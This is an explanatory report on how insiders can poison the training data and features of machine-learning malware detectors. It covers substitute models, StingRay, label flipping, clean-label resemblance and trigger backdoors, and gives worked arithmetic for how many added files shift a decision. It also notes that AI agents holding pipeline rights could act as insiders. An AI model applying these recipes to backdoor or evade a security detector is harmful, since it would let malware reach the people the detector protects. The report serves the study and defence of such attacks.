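# Insider Tampering with the Training Data and Features of Machine-Learning Security Models

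## How a security model is trained, and who can change it

A security model is a machine-learning model that decides whether a file, message, connection or user action is malicious. Antivirus products use these models to judge programs before they run, mail services use them to filter spam, and companies use them to watch networks and staff accounts for signs of intrusion. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, derives the model's rules from past examples, so anyone who can change those examples, or the software that measures them, can change what the model lets through. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for changing what a model learns by manipulating its training data or training process.

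Most of the research is about outsiders who slip bad examples into a public source. An insider, meaning anyone who acts with legitimate access to the system, has an advantage over them. Insiders can try to give the model a tolerance, which is a tendency to pass a chosen set of malicious inputs while behaving normally on all others. How easy this is depends on the training pipeline (the steps between the raw data and the released model) and on who controls each step.

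### From raw files to a released detector

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malware detector is built in enough detail to follow from beginning to end. Its dataset is meant for researchers, not customers, but the steps are close to those that *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes as typical of commercial products.

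Training a security model starts with collecting files. Every day from September 2023 to December 2024, the EMBER2024 team listed files that people had just submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. The team removed near-duplicates and took a fixed number of malicious and benign files each week, about 3.2 million in all. Severi and colleagues estimate that security companies need far more, tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. The companies therefore rely on feeds that anyone can submit to, and may add a small number of files they have vetted themselves.

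Next, each file needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five antivirus products with no known business ties to each other detected it. They labelled it benign if no product detected it on a scan at least 30 days after submission, and discarded files that met neither condition. The waiting period matters because no product had at first detected 6,315 of their malicious files.

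Feature code, the software that selects and computes measurements of each file, turns the file into a row of numbers called a feature vector, and the model receives only that row. In EMBER2024 the row has 2,568 entries. They include the file's size, its number of sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program), details of its digital signature, and its entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, which tends to be high in compressed or encrypted files. People choose these measurements, and for this version the team gave fewer entries to section names, added 88 that record errors and warnings during parsing, and switched to a different software library for reading the files. Such choices change what a model can detect, even if every training example stays the same.

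The team trained the model with LightGBM, a program that builds hundreds of small decision trees and adds up their outputs. They used the first 52 weeks of files for training and the last 12 for testing. The model gives each file a score, and someone must set the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, malicious files that the model passes, but increases false positives, harmless files that it flags. With a threshold that allowed one false positive per hundred harmless files, the EMBER2024 model caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set.

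That figure does not last, since malware changes. The model did worse on 75 malware families absent from its training data, and companies retrain their detectors for this reason. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated a company that takes in new files automatically. A three-model filter labels each file benign or malicious or leaves it unlabelled, and doubtful files can go to a human analyst. In a working product, analysts also examine customers' alerts, and their verdicts are added to the training set as new labels. Some pipelines choose which new files to learn from. The pipeline examined in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) selects the files that differ most from earlier data for retraining. This rule also favours files that an attacker has deliberately made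 unusual.

### A toy detector

A toy detector might train on 100,000 files, half benign and half malicious. It uses four features of each file: the number of sections, the entropy on a scale from 0 to 8, the number of functions imported from system libraries, and a 1 or 0 for whether the file has a valid signature. The feature vector (5, 6.2, 150, 1) describes a signed program with five sections, medium entropy and 150 imports.

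Suppose that training produces a rule that uses only two of the four features. The rule subtracts one hundredth of the number of imports from the entropy and flags the file if the result exceeds 6. The signed program scores 6.2 − 1.5 = 4.7 and passes. An unsigned, compressed file with the vector (3, 7.5, 20, 0) scores 7.5 − 0.2 = 7.3 and is flagged. On a chart with entropy and imports as its axes, a straight line called the decision boundary separates flagged files from passed files. A model built from trees also separates them with a boundary, but that boundary is jagged and has as many dimensions as the model has features.

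The example company also keeps a trusted test set of another 100,000 labelled files, half benign and half malicious. These files are not used in training, and the people who build the model cannot access them. The detector wrongly flags 500 of the benign files and misses 2,500 of the malicious ones. It classifies the other 97,000 correctly, an accuracy of 97%.

This detector is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) contrast malware classification with learning what normal network traffic looks like from unlabelled data. A model that learns normal behaviour in this way is an anomaly detector, and its learned description of that behaviour is its baseline. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a very simple kind, which averages all its training points and flags anything more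 than a set distance from the average. If an employee opens 40 files on an average day and the set distance is 30, a day with 90 files raises an alarm. Because behaviour shifts over time, such detectors keep updating the average with new data, which usually nobody verifies first.

### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can get the compressed file past the toy detector by evasion or by poisoning. Evasion disguises the file and leaves the model unchanged. Adding 200 imports that the program never uses lowers the file's score from 7.3 to 5.3, so it passes. Poisoning moves the model's boundary so that the file passes as it is. The attacker has to repeat evasion for each new file, and the next retraining may undo it. Poisoning takes more work at first but, as Severi and colleagues point out, can get many different pieces of malware past the detector.

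An attacker can also use the two together, first poisoning the model so that it learns to treat a certain combination of feature values, called a trigger, as a sign of harmlessness, and later giving the malware that same combination. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that these "backdoor" attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

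Poisoning can have different goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls it an integrity violation when malicious activity evades detection and the system otherwise works normally, and an availability violation when the system stops being useful to its legitimate users. In a detector, an integrity violation shows up as false negatives, while an availability violation often produces so many false positives that the operator switches the detector off. A tolerance is an integrity violation, and it must be narrow to stay hidden.

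In a much broader experiment, Dolejš and colleagues added disguised malware with benign labels to a training set until it made up 2.85% of the total. The retrained detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.6%. Any team that tests its models would see a drop of that size. The model still ranked malicious files above benign ones about as well as before, so much of the damage seems to have come from the threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Performance stayed stable when files of the same kind were added with correct labels.

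### Six rights and the people who hold them

What an insider can do to the toy detector depends on permissions. Six of them matter, and they can be called pipeline rights.

| Right | What it allows | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See the feature vectors, the labels and the feature code | Most of the team |
| Add | Put new files into the training set | Data engineers, who run the collection |
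| Label | Decide whether a file counts as benign or malicious | Labellers, and analysts through their verdicts |
| Edit or delete | Alter or remove records already in the training set | Data engineers |
| Change feature code | Alter how the pipeline selects and computes features | Feature developers |
| Approve a release | Put a new model and its threshold into service | A release approver, often a team lead |

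Companies divide these rights differently, and in a small team one engineer may hold all six. The NIST taxonomy also has six entries, but it classifies attackers by capability rather than by job. It has no entry for approving a release. Its entry for control of training data covers both inserting samples and modifying existing ones, though the difference matters a great deal when a company decides what a data engineer's account may do.

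*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including vendors and repair staff. Some insiders do harm through carelessness or by accident, others do it deliberately, and some collude with outsiders. Security Magazine adds the compromised insider, whose credentials or device an attacker has taken over. An attacker who logs in as a feature developer has the same rights as that developer.

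Software can hold these rights too. Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that insider threats now include machine accounts and AI agents. He adds that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. An agent that fetches new files, labels the easy ones and proposes changes to the feature code would hold three rights that a company might otherwise give to three people.

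Official guidance has begun to mention the problem. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide CISA revised in September 2026 warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. This warning is probably a small part of the guide, since Infosecurity Magazine describes the new AI material as covering only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

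### Append and write

Research on poisoning has mostly studied attackers with fewer rights than insiders have. The reason, according to Kloft and Laskov (2010), is that poisoning, as they define it, makes sense for an attacker who has no "write" permission to the training data and must trick the algorithm with an "append" permission, by sending new data. Their attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data, which amounts to read permission, but cannot alter existing points.

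Later work mostly keeps to that pattern and often gives the attacker less knowledge. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can only add data points and never sees the actual training set. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, the attacker knows a tenth of the initial training files and cannot assign wrong labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the victim's pipeline. The attacker submits files that antivirus engines will mislabel and waits for detector developers to collect them.

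Some papers consider stronger attackers. Papernot and colleagues list attackers who modify the data directly or tamper with the learning algorithm, and many papers on backdoors assume a company that hands its training to a dishonest contractor. Severi and colleagues consider the contractor scenario a poor fit for security companies, which prefer to train in-house or at least keep full control of the software. That argument is sound for contractors, but it does not rule out tampering by the employees who exercise that control.

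The questionnaire study *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) seems to point the other way. It found that access to training data is often constrained in practice, and that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an unrealistic share of it. This objection is serious when the attacker is an outsider. To supply 5% of the toy detector's training set, an outsider would have to craft 5,000 files, get the company to collect them, and have the antivirus products label them as hoped. A data engineer with edit access could change 5,000 stored labels with one command. The engineer's limits are the chance of discovery and any restrictions the company has placed on the account.

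### What counts as tolerance

Let F be the detector that the company would have trained on clean data, and G the one it actually has. Both return 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Let T be the set of malicious inputs that the attacker wants to protect, all of which F would flag. G has a perfect tolerance for T if

- G(x) = F(x) for every input x outside T, and
- G(x) = 0 for every input x in T.

Severi and colleagues define the goal of a backdoor in this way, with T made up of malware that carries the trigger. No real attack meets the definition exactly, because any two rounds of training produce slightly different models. Jagielski and colleagues offer a version that allows for degrees. Target damage is the loss of performance on the chosen group, and collateral damage is the loss everywhere else. The attacker wants high target damage and almost no collateral damage. In their test on CIFAR-10,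 a standard collection of small photographs, adding 126 training points produced a 74% error rate on one group of similar images, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. The attack needed no trigger because the images in the group already resembled one another. T can also be very small. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that earlier backdoors in malware classifiers were detectable, and proposed one that protects only a single author's malware.

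Suppose that T accounts for 25 of the 100,000 files in the toy company's trusted test set. The clean detector flags all 25 and the poisoned one misses them all. Total misses rise from 2,500 to 2,525, and accuracy falls from 97% to 96.975%. If the company had drawn a different 100,000 files, chance alone would typically have moved accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, twice as much as the poisoning did. As Papernot and colleagues explain, test accuracy estimates an average, so a model can be wrong throughout a rare region of its inputs and still score well.

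Comparing the old and new detectors file by file would be more sensitive, since all 25 verdicts change in the same direction. But retraining without tampering also changes verdicts, and if it changes 600 of them, someone has to notice what these 25 have in common. If T depends on a trigger, the comparison won't reveal the tampering, because no file in the test set carries the trigger, and the poisoned detector scores exactly 97%.

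## What an attacker gains from reading the data and features

Someone with read access, which most of the team has, can build a private copy of the detector and test poisoned examples on it, so that only the successful ones go into the real pipeline. Read access alone does not let anyone change what the model learns, but some readers can also add files, and others can pass what they know to an outsider, who submits the files to a public feed.

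### Substitute models

An attacker trains a substitute model to stand in for a model they cannot experiment on. An outsider has to collect public files and guess the features and algorithm. An insider at the toy company can copy the 100,000 feature vectors and labels, run the same training program and get almost the same detector.

The insider can estimate the effect of added examples by training the substitute with and without them. Suppose a malicious file scores 6.3 on the substitute, which flags anything above 6. The insider adds 20 crafted examples and retrains, and the file now scores 6.2. If further examples have the same effect, about 60 in all will lower the score to 6, and the file will no longer be flagged. The insider can also test the retrained substitute on other files to check that its accuracy has not dropped enough for anyone to notice.

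A substitute model can work well without being an exact copy. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* simulated attackers who knew a tenth of the training files and trained a small neural network on them. They used it to compute a single change that they could apply to any piece of malware. The change affected only 17 of 2,381 features, and with a moderate limit on its size, it got 97.6% of the malware past the real classifier without any poisoning.

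The substitute does not have to be the same type of model either. Severi and colleagues used a neural network to choose a trigger and then poisoned a LightGBM detector with it. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the detector's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger by about 82 percentage points. They also found that the attack worked nearly as well when the attacker used only a fifth of the training data. In both studies, however, the substitute used the same features as the real detector.

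### Influential features and neighbouring inputs

An attacker can also use a substitute to learn which features matter most. These are easy to see in the toy detector's rule but not in a model made of hundreds of trees, so the attacker can use attribution scores, which divide a single prediction among the features that produced it. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the file's score and the average score.

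Suppose that the average file in the toy company's data has an entropy of 6.5 and 120 imports, which gives a score of 6.5 − 1.2 = 5.3. The compressed file with the vector (3, 7.5, 20, 0) scores 7.3, two points more. Its entropy is 1 above average and it has 100 fewer imports than average, so each of these two features gets an attribution of one point. Features with positive attributions move the score towards a malicious verdict, and those with negative attributions move it towards a harmless one. The number of sections and the signature get an attribution of zero because the rule ignores them, so an attacker would gain nothing by changing them.

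Severi and colleagues added up these scores for each feature over all the files in a dataset. A large negative total means that the feature usually counts as evidence of harmlessness. The sum of the absolute values shows how strongly the feature affects verdicts in either direction.

If the model is a neural network, attackers can also use the distances between inputs to choose poisoned examples. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. The list from a middle layer is the network's learned representation of the input, and it works like a set of coordinates. Two inputs with similar raw features can lie far apart in this representation. Inputs that lie close together tend to get the same verdict, so a poisoned example has more influence on the verdict for a malicious file if it lies near that file. An attacker needs a good substitute model to find such examples.

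In a malware-detection example from *Empirical Analysis*, a simulated company ran its classifier alongside CADE, a tool that sends files unlike the training data to an analyst. CADE uses its own neural network to measure how far a file lies from the centres of the benign and malicious groups. Attackers who had a substitute only for the classifier could get malware past it by making large changes, but those changes moved the malware away from the benign centre, so CADE flagged more of it. Attackers with a substitute for CADE's network saw their success fall less as the changes grew. Learning which other tools a company runs can therefore be as useful to an attacker as reading the classifier's settings.

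### The FAIL model

Poisoning studies make such different assumptions about what the attacker knows that their results are hard to compare. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing every attacker along the same four dimensions:

- Features: which of the detector's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the training method and its settings.
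- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Full read access gives an insider everything in the first three, but not necessarily leverage. For instance, an insider may know that a detector uses a program's reputation among customers but be unable to improve that reputation.

### How StingRay works

Suciu and colleagues also designed StingRay, an attack they could run with different amounts of knowledge. It is meant to make a detector pass one chosen malicious input, the target, without altering the target or controlling any labels.

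The attacker trains a substitute model on whatever data and features they know. They pick a harmless example that already resembles the target and copy a few of the target's features into it. In the Android version, they copy about ten, such as a request for permission to see the phone's Wi-Fi status. The altered app is still harmless, so "benign" is its correct label. The attacker adds it to the substitute's training data, retrains, and repeats with other harmless apps. Each one carries different features of the target, and together they train the model to treat those features as signs of harmlessness.

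The attacker stops when the substitute lets the target through, or gives up after a set number of examples. They also abandon the attack if the substitute's overall performance has dropped too far. The full version also discards any example that has too much effect on its own, which helped StingRay get past the poison filters it was tested against.

StingRay depends on other people labelling the crafted apps as benign. Suciu and colleagues tested whether this would happen by building real apps and submitting them to VirusTotal. They built 11,847 of these from apps that VirusTotal still rated as harmless, and VirusTotal rated 89% of the 11,847 as harmless too. An attacker without permission to label data can therefore get the desired label most of the time.

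### What missing knowledge costs the attacker

The main test used Drebin, an Android malware detector from academic research. Drebin checks each app for 545,333 features, including permissions, system functions and web addresses in the code. It is a linear model, so it adds up the weights of the features present and flags the app if the total is too high. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks, each of which could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. They then repeated the attacks, giving the attacker less knowledge.

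| What the attacker knows | Success predicted by the substitute | Success against the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| All but the training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| All but the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| All features, a tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| All features, no training examples but 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |

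When the attacker had full knowledge, half of the attacks succeeded, and the successful ones needed an average of 77 added apps. Most of the failed attacks reached the limit of 425 added apps, perhaps because their targets were too far from the decision boundary. The detector's overall performance barely changed in any of the tests.

Knowing the features helped attackers most. Attackers who lacked 40% of the features did much worse than attackers who lacked 90% of the training examples. They also overestimated their success. With 20% of the features, the substitute model predicted success in 79% of cases, but the attack worked in only 3%. A fully informed attacker could tell in advance which half of the attacks would work and skip the rest.

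Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the substitute being a very inaccurate approximation of the real detector. For example, a malicious app might have ten suspicious features. The real detector gives each a weight of 1 and flags any total above 5, so it flags the app, which scores 10. An attacker who knows only two of the features trains a substitute that relies only on those two, with a weight of 5 each. The attacker then adds enough harmless examples with these features to halve both weights. The app's score falls from 10 to 5 on the substitute, which lets it pass, but only to 9 on the real detector, which still flags it because the other eight features keep their full weight.

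### Why hiding pixels made little difference

StingRay's results on images were quite different. The team attacked a neural network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. They chose 100 target pictures and added up to 64 crafted ones for each. Attackers who could see whole pictures succeeded 70% of the time. When the team hid the border of every picture from the attackers, those who saw 66% of the pixels succeeded 71% of the time, and those who saw 39% succeeded 63% of the time.

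According to Suciu and colleagues, the outer parts of a picture are less specific to it than the rest. The main object is usually near the middle, and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so an attacker can still use the visible part to find pictures close to the target in the learned representation. A hidden Android feature is harder to make up for, since an app's permissions reveal little about which web addresses its code contains. The image test was also mild, because hiding the middle of each picture might have hurt the attackers much more.

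Hiding features can stop other attacks, even on images. The same team tried an existing evasion method on a network that reads handwritten digits. It worked 80% of the time when the attacker knew every pixel, 7% when the attacker knew 62% of the pixels, and 3% when the attacker knew 32%. Evasion seems to require more exact knowledge of the decision boundary than StingRay does.

Full knowledge did not give a perfect forecast for the photographs either. The substitute predicted 78% success but the attack achieved 70%, because the training software processed examples in a slightly different order on each run. An insider who copies a neural network's data and code exactly still faces some of this uncertainty. For the linear Android detector, there was no such gap between predicted and actual success.

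### Newer work on unknown features

Most poisoning research since then has not studied the question. Dolejš and colleagues assume the attacker has roughly the same features as the defender, and leave the case of different features to future work. *Empirical Analysis* notes that the earlier substitute-model studies it builds on also used the victim's features.

One result from Dolejš and colleagues shows how much the match between the model an attacker practises on and the model under attack can matter. They disguised malware to evade MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, and then tested it on their substitute model, which uses computed features. Only 0.3% of it got through. When they disguised malware by trial and error against the substitute itself, up to 50.8% got through.

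*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found that malware disguised to evade one of three detectors often failed to evade the other two, and gave the detectors' different features as a main reason. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with seven types of Android detector and three feature sets of 379, 10,000 and 11,912 entries. They used a substitute detector to train a program to disguise malware by adding code from harmless apps. The program then had up to 20 tries per app against the real detector, which returned only a verdict.

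When the substitute had the same features and model type as the real detector, 96.6% of the malware evaded detection. A different model type reduced this to 87.4%, and different features reduced it to 78.8%. Code that the real detector does not measure has no effect on its classification, and a program trained on 379 features has learned little about the thousands of others in a larger set.

The disguises did much worse when the attackers prepared them on the substitute without any tries against the real detector. Success was 59.4% with matching features and model type, 44.7% with a different model type and 42.5% with different features. So hiding the features slowed these attackers down, but a few tries made up for much of what they did not know. The three feature sets also overlap, so the attackers always had some knowledge of the real features. An outsider who poisons training data would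 find it harder to learn by trying, because the result of each attempt appears only after the company retrains its model.

### Feature secrecy as a defence

Suciu and colleagues point out that commercial detectors often combine well-known features with undisclosed ones, and they conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising way to protect a linear classifier from attacks. The case for secrecy is strong against outsiders. In the Drebin test, secrecy cut StingRay's success rate from 50% to 12% or less and made the attackers' own trial runs misleading. However, those attackers did not adapt. An attacker who suspected that features were missing could add more examples than the substitute model indicated were needed, at a greater risk of discovery.

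Nobody seems to know how many companies keep their features secret. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI and asked about this, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were useless for analysis. The answers about access to training data were clearer. About 72% said that third parties had none, and 6.6% said that the data was public. These figures don't cover employees, so they don't show how many people inside a company can read the data.

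The secrecy argument fails for insiders, who need the features to do their jobs. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made the general objection in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can replace it after a leak. A feature list makes a poor key because most of the team can read it, and replacing it means rewriting feature code and training a new model. Some detectors also run on customers' computers, where a patient outsider could reverse-engineer the feature code.

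Deqiang Li, Qianmu Li and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *SoK: Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*. They agree that knowing the defender's features is critical to an attacker's success, and propose that defenders randomise them, which is closer to Kerckhoffs's approach. For example, a company could use a different random selection of features each time it retrains. Someone who had read the feature code would know all the candidates but not the current selection. The company would have to restrict access to the selection and to the finished model, and might lose some accuracy by leaving out useful features.

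Limiting leverage is another defence that does not depend on secrecy. When StingRay's attackers knew everything about Drebin but could change only the 40% of features that come from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, their success rate fell from 50% to 32%. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a model that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attackers could post tweets but not alter the databases, and only 6% of their attacks worked. Against a model that predicts data breaches, attackers with little leverage succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 63% for those with more. Limiting leverage did not reduce the attack's success on the photographs.

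These limits apply to attackers who have to change an app, a tweet or a company's reputation to change a feature. An insider who can edit the stored feature vectors can change any of the numbers directly.

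## How added examples make a classifier tolerant

Suppose the toy company replaces its straight-line rule with a decision tree that is just as accurate. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to a file's features, such as whether the file has more than eight sections, to sort it into a small group called a leaf. A new file's score is the share of training examples in its leaf that are malicious, and the company flags any file that scores 50% or more.

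One leaf of the decision tree holds files with more than eight sections and fewer than ten imports. Only 25 of the 100,000 training files have this combination, 20 malicious and 5 benign, so the leaf's score is 20/25, or 80%, and the detector flags every file that reaches it. An insider then adds 100 correctly labeled benign files with the same combination. The leaf now holds 20 malicious files and 105 benign ones, so its score falls to 20/125, or 16%, and the detector passes every file that reaches it, including the malware.

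The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has added or altered, is only 0.1%. About 25 files in the trusted test set should have the same combination, 20 of them malicious. Before the poisoning, the detector wrongly flagged the 5 benign ones. It now passes those but misses the 20 malicious ones, so its errors rise from 3,000 to 3,015 and its accuracy falls from 97% to 96.985%.

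### Why sparse regions are easy to change

The 100 added files succeed because so few clean files share their leaf. If a leaf holds m malicious and b benign files, and the company flags files with scores of t or more, the attacker needs to add more than m/t − (m + b) benign files. For the rare combination, this is 20/0.5 − 25 = 15, so 16 files would have been enough. A leaf with 2,000 malicious and 500 benign files also has a score of 80%, but the attacker would need to add more than 1,500 files to bring it below the threshold. Adding 100 would lower the score only to 77%.

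Real detectors combine many trees, and their training programs often set a minimum leaf size. If the minimum is 50 files, the original 25 have to share a leaf with similar files and receive that leaf's classification. The 100 added files bring the group to 125, enough for its own leaf. Poisoning can therefore make the model separate files that it would have grouped with others if trained on the clean data.

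Severi and colleagues describe how, in classifiers generally, poisoned examples form a dense cluster in the feature space and training shifts the decision boundary to fit them. Nearby clean examples counteract this shift. The attack works best where clean examples are few or where the model's confidence was already low.

Local exceptions are harder to create in a linear model such as Drebin, because harmless examples that lower a feature's weight lower it for every file with that feature. To limit the effect on other files, the attacker has to change many weights slightly, choosing changes that add up to a significant effect only for the chosen malware.

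### Three routes and the rights they need

An attacker can fill a region with benign labels by three routes.

| Route | What goes into the training set | Right needed | What the attacker does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Malicious examples labelled benign | Label or edit; add is enough if the attacker can fool the labelling step | Uses the malware as it is |
| Resemblance | Benign examples that share features with the chosen malware | Add | Uses the malware as it is |
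| Trigger | Benign examples that carry a chosen combination of feature values | Add | Gives the malware the same combination |

Resemblance and triggers are both forms of clean-label poisoning, which uses only correctly labeled examples, so an analyst who rechecks the labels will find nothing wrong. The 100 files in the toy example work by resemblance if the attacker's malware already has more than eight sections and fewer than ten imports. If the attacker has to give the malware those features afterwards, the combination is a trigger.

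### Wrong labels

An attacker who can relabel files needs the fewest changes. Relabelling a malicious file in the rare leaf as benign removes a malicious example and adds a benign one, so changing 8 labels lowers the score to 12/25, or 48%. A data engineer with permission to delete records could instead remove 16 of the malicious ones. That would leave 4 malicious files and 5 benign ones, with no false records to find.

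Which labels the attacker changes matters more than how many. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels at random for eight types of malware classifier, as an attacker who knows nothing about the model might. Flipping a random 10% of the toy company's labels would change 10,000 of them, yet the rare leaf would still score about 74%. Random flips spread their damage over all kinds of files and don't make the classifier tolerate a chosen group.

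Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used wrong labels much more selectively. They disguised malware with five programs, then trained classifiers on data that included some of the disguised files. They varied how many disguised files they added and how many of those they labelled benign, which gave 99 classifiers for each of two datasets.

A classifier trained on a dataset with 17 malware families and no disguised files missed 26.1% of the disguised malware in the test. When disguised files labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, the classifier missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed at 0.996. The disguising programs probably leave similar marks on every file they alter, and the classifier may have learned to treat those marks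 as harmless.

When Košťál and Jureček labelled the same files correctly, the classifier missed fewer disguised files than before. But labelling a fifth of the same files as benign was enough to make it miss more, at every poisoning rate from 0.1% to 20%.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% comes from an unusually narrow dataset. A clean classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in Košťál and Jureček's other, more varied dataset. A clean classifier trained on the varied dataset already missed 72.9% of disguised files, so poisoning had less room to raise the miss rate. A faulty program also put duplicate vectors into the poisoned data. Košťál and Jureček think this made little difference, though duplicates do make a cluster of poisoned examples denser.

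The poisoned detector of Dolejš and colleagues, by contrast, became noticeably worse at detecting ordinary malware, perhaps because they had changed the most damaging files so little, adding only two imports to each. This disguise changed the substitute model's classification of just 2.9% of malware. The researchers suggest that such lightly changed files lie closer to the decision boundary. The files also still look like ordinary malware, so a detector that learns to classify them as benign will also misclassify other malware.

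When the team disguised the files heavily, poisoned files made up 6.7% of the training set instead of 2.85%, yet the detector caught 93.1% of malware, down from 94.7% before the attack. An attacker who wants a hidden tolerance therefore has to mislabel files that lie some distance from ordinary malware. The evidence is thin because the team poisoned a preliminary set of 12,500 files only once, whereas a working pipeline takes in files continuously.

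### Wrong labels from antivirus products

An attacker who cannot label data may still get wrong labels into a pipeline that copies its labels from antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* exploits the fact that antivirus products often look for short, specific patterns, while a learned detector summarises much more of the file. A tiny change to a malware file can make the antivirus products change their label from malicious to benign, yet barely alter the file's feature vector. The company then trains its detector on a vector labelled "benign" that is very close to that of known malware.

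The team tested the attack on eight detectors, using about 169,000 training files labeled by 13 antivirus products. They chose 30 pieces of malware to protect and added 5 to 100 altered copies of each.

| Copies added per target | Share of the training set per target | Success in protecting the malware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 85% |
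| 100 | 0.06% | 97% |

The detectors' average F1 score on clean files barely changed, from 97.43% to 97.37%. However, the team poisoned each detector to miss all 30 pieces of malware at once and to flag 30 harmless programs. At 100 copies per target, the poison therefore made up 3.7% of the training set. In another test with a single piece of malware as the target, 100 copies were enough to fool all eight detectors.

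The attack only partly worked on VirusTotal, which uses many more products. Altered malware still set off 29 products on average, down from 52, which is far too many for it to be labeled benign in a dataset such as EMBER2024. The same team had more success making harmless programs look malicious, which causes false alarms but does not hide malware. An insider with permission to label files would not have to fool any antivirus product.

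### Harmless examples that resemble the target

Attackers who can only add correctly labelled files can choose or build ones that resemble the malware, as StingRay did for single Android apps. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried this for whole malware families with a method from image recognition. For a malicious file t and a similar benign file b, the method searches for a feature vector x that minimises

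‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the learned representation of x. The expression ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the model represents x much as it represents the malware. The expression ‖x − b‖² is small when x has hardly changed from the benign file and so still deserves its label. The number β sets the balance between the two aims.

Shapira and colleagues tested the method on 234 families from the EMBER dataset. At a 1% poisoning rate, a LightGBM detector caught 47% of the target family on average, down from 95%. If the training data contained no malware from that family, the detector caught only 39%, since nothing in the data directly contradicted the poisoned examples.

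The attack was too broad to stay hidden. It cut overall accuracy from 98% to 95% at the 1% rate, and by about ten points at 8%. Files within one family vary and share many features with other malware, so a detector that learns to accept the whole family also makes mistakes on other files. The method could also change any feature, including some that nobody can change in a real program without breaking it.

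### Triggers

An attacker who uses a trigger can pick any combination of feature values that is rare in clean data, and does not need to look for a sparse region around existing malware.

Severi and colleagues tested triggers on an earlier version of EMBER, which had 600,000 training files, half of them benign, and 2,351 features per file. They used SHAP to find features that strongly influenced verdicts and chose a value for each that already occurred in benign files. They wrote these values into the vectors of some benign examples, left the labels unchanged and trained a LightGBM detector on the altered data. They then put the same values into malware that a clean detector had caught. The table gives the share of this malware that the poisoned detector still caught.

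| Features in the trigger | 1,500 poisoned examples (0.25%) | 3,000 (0.5%) | 6,000 (1%) | 12,000 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.9% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 30.9% | 10.1% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

In every case, accuracy on files without the trigger stayed at about 98.6%. With 8 features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector missed more than 97% of the malware that carried the trigger.

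A longer trigger can make up for fewer poisoned examples. A 16-feature trigger with 1,500 poisoned examples did slightly more damage than an 8-feature trigger with 6,000. Rarity alone cannot explain this, because triggers with only three or four features already matched no clean files. A longer trigger probably helps because it affects more of the trees' splits and leaves fewer of the malware's original feature values to indicate that the file is malicious.

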